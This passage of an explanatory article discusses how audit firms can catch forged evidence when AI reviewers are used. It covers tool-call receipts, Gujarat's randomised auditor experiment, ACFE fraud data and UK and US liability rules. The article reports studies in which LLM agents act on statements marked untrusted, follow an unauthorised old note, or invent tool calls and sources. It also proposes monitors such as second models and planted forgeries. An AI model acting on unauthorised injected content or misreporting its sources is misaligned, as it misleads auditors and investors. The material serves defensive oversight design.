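| Asking the model twice | 45% | 12% |

Receipts caught 94.2% of invented tool calls but only 78.4% of invented web sources. The six error types were equally common, and their detection rates average about 87%, so the overall rate of 91% may be slightly too high. Basu inserted the errors systematically, and real ones may be subtler.

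In the £10 million example, a receipt would reveal if a model's output falsely stated that it had read the bank feed. It would not help if the feed came from a fake bank, because the software would issue a valid receipt for the false balance. Basu explicitly excludes this case.

The receipts are also weaker than digital signatures because the same secret key makes and checks the code, so an outside inspector who could verify a receipt could also forge one. An audit firm that wanted to convince its regulator would do better to sign receipts with a private key that its audit teams can't use. The published formula also leaves out the recorded count and the other extracted facts, although Basu writes that changing the count would invalidate a receipt. The firm should include these facts in the formula or recheck them against the original result.

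### Do models respect the labels?

Even accurate records help only if the model uses them. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, tested this on 450 tasks in which an AI agent had to choose its next action, such as which order to change. They added a statement to each task and labelled it as coming from either a trusted or an untrusted source, keeping everything else the same. The instructions specified which sources the agent could act on.

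Switching the label changed what the five open-weight models did in 5.4% of cases when the statement conflicted with the correct action, and in 1.7% when it supported the correct action. The labels therefore had some effect, and marking a conflicting statement as untrusted corrected more mistakes than it caused. But even when marked as untrusted, conflicting statements raised the models' error rate to 9.5%, from 6.7% without any added statement.

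Without the explicit rule about sources, that 9.5% rose to 14.9%. Most of the benefit came from two models: the rule cut Mistral's errors from 20.8% to 2.7% and Llama's from 13.7% to 7.4%. DeepSeek's did not improve. An audit firm should write such a rule, but it can't assume its model will follow it. The models were fairly small, the tasks were artificial, and the labels were only words in the prompt, so the percentages are a poor guide to the error rates of current audit systems.

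Another test resembles an audit in which the bank has not replied. Liao and colleagues removed one piece of valid evidence from each task and left the unauthorised material in place. In 2.4% of comparisons, the model answered correctly with all the evidence, incorrectly after the removal, and correctly again once the unauthorised material was also removed. In one example, a traveller had authorised two bags, but an old note said four. The model chose two when it had the authorisation and four when the authorisation was removed.

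An AI reviewer could make the same mistake with the £10 million by relying on the company's PDF when the bank's reply is missing. Software outside the model can prevent this by blocking any record whose route is "uploaded by the company" from filling the "confirmed balance" field.

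## Surprise checks, second sources and independent reviewers

A digital signature or a data feed can show that the £10 million figure came from the bank, but not that the person who supplied it was honest. Neither protects investors if the auditor is part of the fraud. Auditors and regulators have older checks for these situations. Some give a liar no time to prepare, some bring in someone with no reason to support the lie, and some require something a liar can't produce.

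### Arriving without an appointment

Suppose a company claims to have 4,000 pallets of stock in four warehouses but has only 1,000. If the auditor books a visit to each warehouse on a different day, the company can drive the same 1,000 pallets between them. It can't do that if four auditors arrive at the same hour without warning. An unannounced count also guards against a warehouse manager who signs false stock records, because the auditor no longer relies on the manager's word.

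A surprise visit fails if someone at the audit firm leaks the date, and it is little use for checking a bank balance, which can't be inspected in person. It also requires travel, staff time and a right of entry negotiated in advance. A security reviewer can run a similar check with less effort by picking a former employee at random during a video call and asking to see immediately whether that person's account still works.

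### A source with a reason to disagree

A second source helps most when telling it the same lie would harm the liar. A borrower who inflates their income for a lender has good reason not to report the same income to the tax authority, because they would owe more tax. If the lender gets the tax record directly from the authority, a false letter from a friendly employer is no longer enough to deceive the lender.

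Suppose a dishonest company has a 2% chance of recruiting an accomplice at one institution. If its chance at a second institution were independent and also 2%, it would succeed at both 0.04% of the time. If a quarter of the companies that succeed at the first also succeed at the second, the risk is 0.5%, still four times lower than with one source. The improvement disappears if the second source only repeats the first. For Wirecard's escrow money, the useful second source was the bank that supposedly held it.

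Checking evidence with a second source usually requires the reviewed party's permission, and often a fee and several days, so reviewers will probably do it only for large or unusual items.

### Watching a record being made

If auditors have to be present when companies generate key evidence, as ICAEW's Esther Mallowah suggested in City AM, an auditor might sit beside the employee who exports the customer list from the accounting system, choose the dates on the spot and take the file immediately. Nobody would then have time to edit the export.

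This check stops an employee from altering files on their way to the auditor, but it doesn't catch staff who have entered false sales in the system itself, because the system would export those too. The auditor can make that deception harder by asking for a report that nobody has prepared. An auditor would have to spend time on every important record, which would use up some of the time that AI saves. Mallowah was describing what auditors may have to do, and nobody had tested the method against forgers.

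### Making the money move

EY asked Wirecard to transfer some of the escrow money as a test transaction. A colluding trustee or bank employee can't pass this kind of test by signing a letter. The auditor should choose the amount at short notice and check which account the payment came from.

A company could still pass the test by borrowing the money. At an interest rate of 5% a year, borrowing £10 million for one night costs about £1,400, although the company would need a willing lender. The auditor should therefore check what entered the account just before the test and what left just after. A transfer of £1 million shows only that the company had that much. The direct costs are mostly bank charges, but a large transfer might require breaking a fixed-term deposit or breach the terms of a trust, so an honest company could refuse the test. The auditor would then need the bank's own records.

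### Changing the people, and listening to them

Some frauds need constant attention. Wasendorf had to intercept every bank statement at Peregrine, which would have been difficult during a long holiday. Making employees change jobs or take leave can expose someone who is colluding, because the replacement sees the real records. Replacing an auditor who has become too close to the client can also help. Neither measure works well against an owner who controls the replacements, and a new auditor takes time to learn the business.

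Tips from insiders are most useful against large conspiracies, which can defeat many of the other checks. If ten people know about a fraud and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. With two people, it is about 10%. A company that wants tips has to run a reporting channel, protect the people who use it, and investigate accusations, some of which will turn out to be false.

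### How investigators say frauds came to light

The best-known figures on fraud detection come from *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators. It covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, internal audit 15% and management review 13%. External audit exposed only about 2%, although 83% of the victims had their accounts audited. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, and customers and vendors almost a third.

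ACFE also compared losses at organisations with and without particular controls:

| Control | Organisations that had it | Median loss with it / without it | Median duration with it / without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise audits | 44% | $74,000 / $149,000 | 8 / 16 months |
| Job rotation or compulsory holidays | 27% | $65,000 / $128,000 | 8 / 12 months |
| Hotline | 73% | $100,000 / $150,000 | 12 / 17 months |
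| Rewards for whistleblowers | 14% | $100,000 / $108,000 | 8 / 12 months |

These differences don't show that surprise audits halve losses, because ACFE did not assign the controls at random, and organisations that carry out surprise audits probably take other precautions too.

The sample is also a poor guide to fraud in general. ACFE invited its certified examiners to describe the largest case each had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, and 2,402 of the 10,276 responses were usable. It accepted only completed investigations in which the examiner was reasonably sure who committed the fraud. The sample therefore omits frauds that nobody discovered and those that examiners chose not to report. About 22% of the respondents were internal auditors and only 2% were external auditors, which may partly explain why external audit appears to find so few frauds.

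More importantly, ACFE studies people who cheat their own employer. About 90% of the cases involved theft or misuse of assets, and only 6% involved false financial statements. The median loss was $104,000, which could be too small for an auditor of a large company to look for. The figures are reasonable evidence that insiders notice things routine checks miss, but much weaker evidence of how often auditors catch a company that forges its bank confirmations.

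### An experiment with 473 polluting factories

Stronger evidence about dishonest reviewers comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute had been required to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the state regulator. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no audit firm could serve the same factory for more than three years in a row.

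But the factories chose and paid the auditors. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors were presumably skipping some measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help in 2009 and 2010. They took 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly placed 233 of them under new rules, leaving the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

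1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and usually a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

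Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of factories under the old rules. There, auditors had reported about 85% of readings as within the legal limit, but only 56% of the repeat readings were. About 29% of the readings therefore falsely showed compliance. The clearest sign of invention was in the readings for airborne particles:

| Particle readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit | Auditors | Re-checks |
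|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 73% | 19% |
| New rules | 39% | 14% |

Under the old rules, auditors apparently wrote down numbers just low enough to pass. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though the particle readings show that some auditors were still making up results.

Several audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more violations at the factories under the new rules, so the improvement did not come only from attracting more honest auditors. This is encouraging for anyone designing a review system, because it suggests that people who file false reports under one set of incentives will file more accurate ones under another.

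The factories under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other factories. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear from the regulator. A few extremely dirty factories under the old rules widened the gap, which shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations if the top 1% of readings are capped. Duflo and colleagues estimated the cost at around $1,300 per factory and, much more tentatively, the benefit at $7,300.

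### Would it work for financial audits?

The experiment tested all four parts together, so its results don't isolate the effect of random assignment. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus mattered, but the researchers did not randomise its introduction. Rotation alone was not enough under the old three-year limit, because each new auditor still depended on the factory for work.

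Financial audits are often harder to re-check than environmental ones. A second auditor who checks a bank balance may have to ask the same dishonest bank employee, while a second environmental team can measure the water at the same outlet. Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that the re-checkers might start taking bribes if the program ran for more than two years. The reports also mattered to factories partly because Gujarat's regulator did cut off power and water. For financial auditors, Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year, because learning a client's books takes longer than taking environmental samples.

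Gujarat adopted random assignment for its environmental audits in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Harvard Gazette's *Pilot project prompts pollution control reforms in Indian State* reported that the new guidelines also required someone to double-check the auditors' work. Adoption shows that the reform was politically possible, but not that it kept working. Simply inspecting more factories was less efficient, because officials had to inspect and threaten many extra plants to get a few to clean up, according to the researchers' grant summary on Grantome.

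### Who checks the reviewer?

Financial auditors have long faced this question. At a US Senate hearing before the Securities Act of 1933 was passed, Senator Alben Barkley asked the accountant Arthur Carter who would audit the auditors. Carter answered, "our conscience." A board member of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) retold the exchange in *From One Acorn to a Thousand Forests*. US audit firms began reviewing one another's work in the 1970s. After accounting scandals contributed to the bankruptcies of Enron and WorldCom in the early 2000s, Congress created the PCAOB to inspect audit firms independently. In 2025 its staff did more than 200 inspections and examined parts of more than 880 audits.

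Inspections achieve little without consequences. The PCAOB found deficiencies in 29 of the 30 BF Borgers audits it inspected, but the firm faced minimal consequences for years, according to Oliver's *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*. Oliver, an accountant, also argues that it is unclear who checks the SOC 2 reports that private companies rely on. The AICPA and state licensing boards both have a role, but a customer reading one of the disputed Delve reports would have struggled to find out whether either had checked it. The Journal of Accountancy reports that the AICPA has clarified its independence rules for this type of work, effective 15 June 2026. Clearer rules help honest auditors, but someone still has to find the auditors who break them.

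### What carries over to AI reviewers

An AI reviewer can't count pallets, and a model that is reading a forged file learns nothing from being told to be independent. But the ideas behind these checks do carry over. The evidence for them comes mostly from human auditors, simulations or experiments on other tasks:

| Check | What researchers have tested | What an AI review system could do (proposed) |
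|---|---|---|
| Random referral | Repeat readings in Gujarat, as part of a package | Send a random share of approved files to a person who contacts the source |
| Differently built models | The same embedded instructions against models from several companies | Have a second company's model read each file separately |
| Planted forgeries | Planted errors in academic papers | Mix staged forgeries into everyday work |
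| Secret sampling rules | Simulated companies that exploit a known schedule | Draw the sample after the company has submitted its files |
| Independent vendors | Random assignment and central payment of human auditors in Gujarat | Let the people who rely on the review choose and pay for the AI |

How well random referral works depends on how the person checks the files. Suppose an AI reviewer has approved 50 forged bank statements among thousands of genuine ones, and the firm refers a random 5% of approved files to a person. The chance of exposing at least one forgery is about 92% if the person always learns the truth by asking the bank, but about 22% if the person just rereads the PDF and misses nine forgeries in ten. Finding one forgery can be enough to reopen the rest, particularly if the same people made them.

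The FRC recommends having one model review another's work, preferably one with different capabilities and biases. This should catch some hallucinations and some forgeries, though both models can miss the same things and neither has confirmed the evidence with the bank. Choosing the model at random would add some protection against a forger who has practised. If the firm picks at random from three models and a forgery fools only one, the forgery succeeds a third of the time. Requiring all three to approve would stop that forgery but cause more false alarms.

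Planted forgeries should arrive through the same upload page as real evidence, so that the system can't treat them differently. The firm would need to keep a separate list of them and remove them before anyone signs the accounts. The forgeries would be especially useful for deciding how much human checking to do. Under the FRC's guidance, lighter review may be appropriate for a tool that has consistently done well in testing, but if every test file was genuine, the firm can't tell from those results how the tool handles a forgery.

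It is fairly easy to keep the sample secret. Software outside the model can pick it once the files are locked, so that neither the company nor most of the audit team knows the choice beforehand. The audit firm would still have to guard against someone rerunning the draw until it picks harmless files, for example by recording every draw in a log that the audit team can't edit.

Changing who pays would be the hardest to arrange. A software supplier has the same reason to prefer a lenient AI product as it has to prefer a lenient auditor. Its customers could instead pay into a fund that assigns the AI vendor and the auditor. The customers would have to agree on the price and on who runs the fund, and the supplier would have to give a vendor it did not choose access to its systems. Gujarat's regulator could order factories to accept a similar arrangement, but a group of customers might not have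 the bargaining power to make a supplier accept one.

Wider use of AI could also reduce the number of insiders who might report a fraud. Suppose everyone on an audit team knows that a partner has concealed a serious doubt, and each person independently has a 5% chance of reporting it. If the team shrinks from ten people to three, the chance of at least one report falls from 40% to 14%. A firm could partly make up for this by having the AI system send unresolved doubts to someone outside the audit team. That person would need the authority to stop the partner from signing.

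### Who answers for a wrong opinion

If an AI reviewer accepts a forged statement for £10 million and the partner signs the accounts, the partner and the firm have to answer for the opinion. In the UK, the firm is responsible for audit quality under the standard ISQM (UK) 1, and the partner in charge of the audit is responsible under ISA (UK) 220. The FRC says both "retain full responsibility" when they use AI. The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) describes its guidance, published on 30 March 2026, as the first on these tools from any audit regulator.

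UK accountancy bodies have taken the same position on individual accountants. According to ACCA's *AI related risks in audit*, their joint committee, the CCAB, has said that AI tools do not reduce an accountant's personal responsibility. The law firm DAC Beachcroft adds that auditors' common law duties are also unchanged, so clients may still be able to sue.

In the US, existing standards still largely govern AI tools, according to CalCPA. For now, a US audit firm can't cite separate AI rules as an excuse. When the PCAOB asked for public comments on its priorities in early 2026, dozens of the letters put AI near the top of the list, according to Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026).

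Even a careful auditor can miss a good forgery, so a firm that is responsible for an audit is not automatically guilty when this happens. A regulator would probably ask what the firm did to obtain reliable evidence, including whether anyone contacted the bank. "The model approved it" would be a weak answer, since the firm chose the model and decided what it could check. The firm might recover some money from the AI company if its contract allows, but it would still have a duty to investors. The audited company's managers have duties too, and ICAEW's Alex Russell told City AM that preventing and detecting fraud is "first and foremost" their job.

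City AM reported that the FRC had fined the four biggest audit firms more than £154 million over five years, before discounts. Fines that large encourage a firm to take care, but they can't give a partner the experience to notice what an AI reviewer has missed. The PCAOB board member who recalled Carter's answer worries that AI will take over the basic work from which junior auditors learn judgement and scepticism. Auditors who have never done that work would then be responsible for reviewing it. This is a personal view about the future, not a finding. A firm could respond by having its trainees handle the random referrals, so that they learn to call the bank and the files get an independent check.
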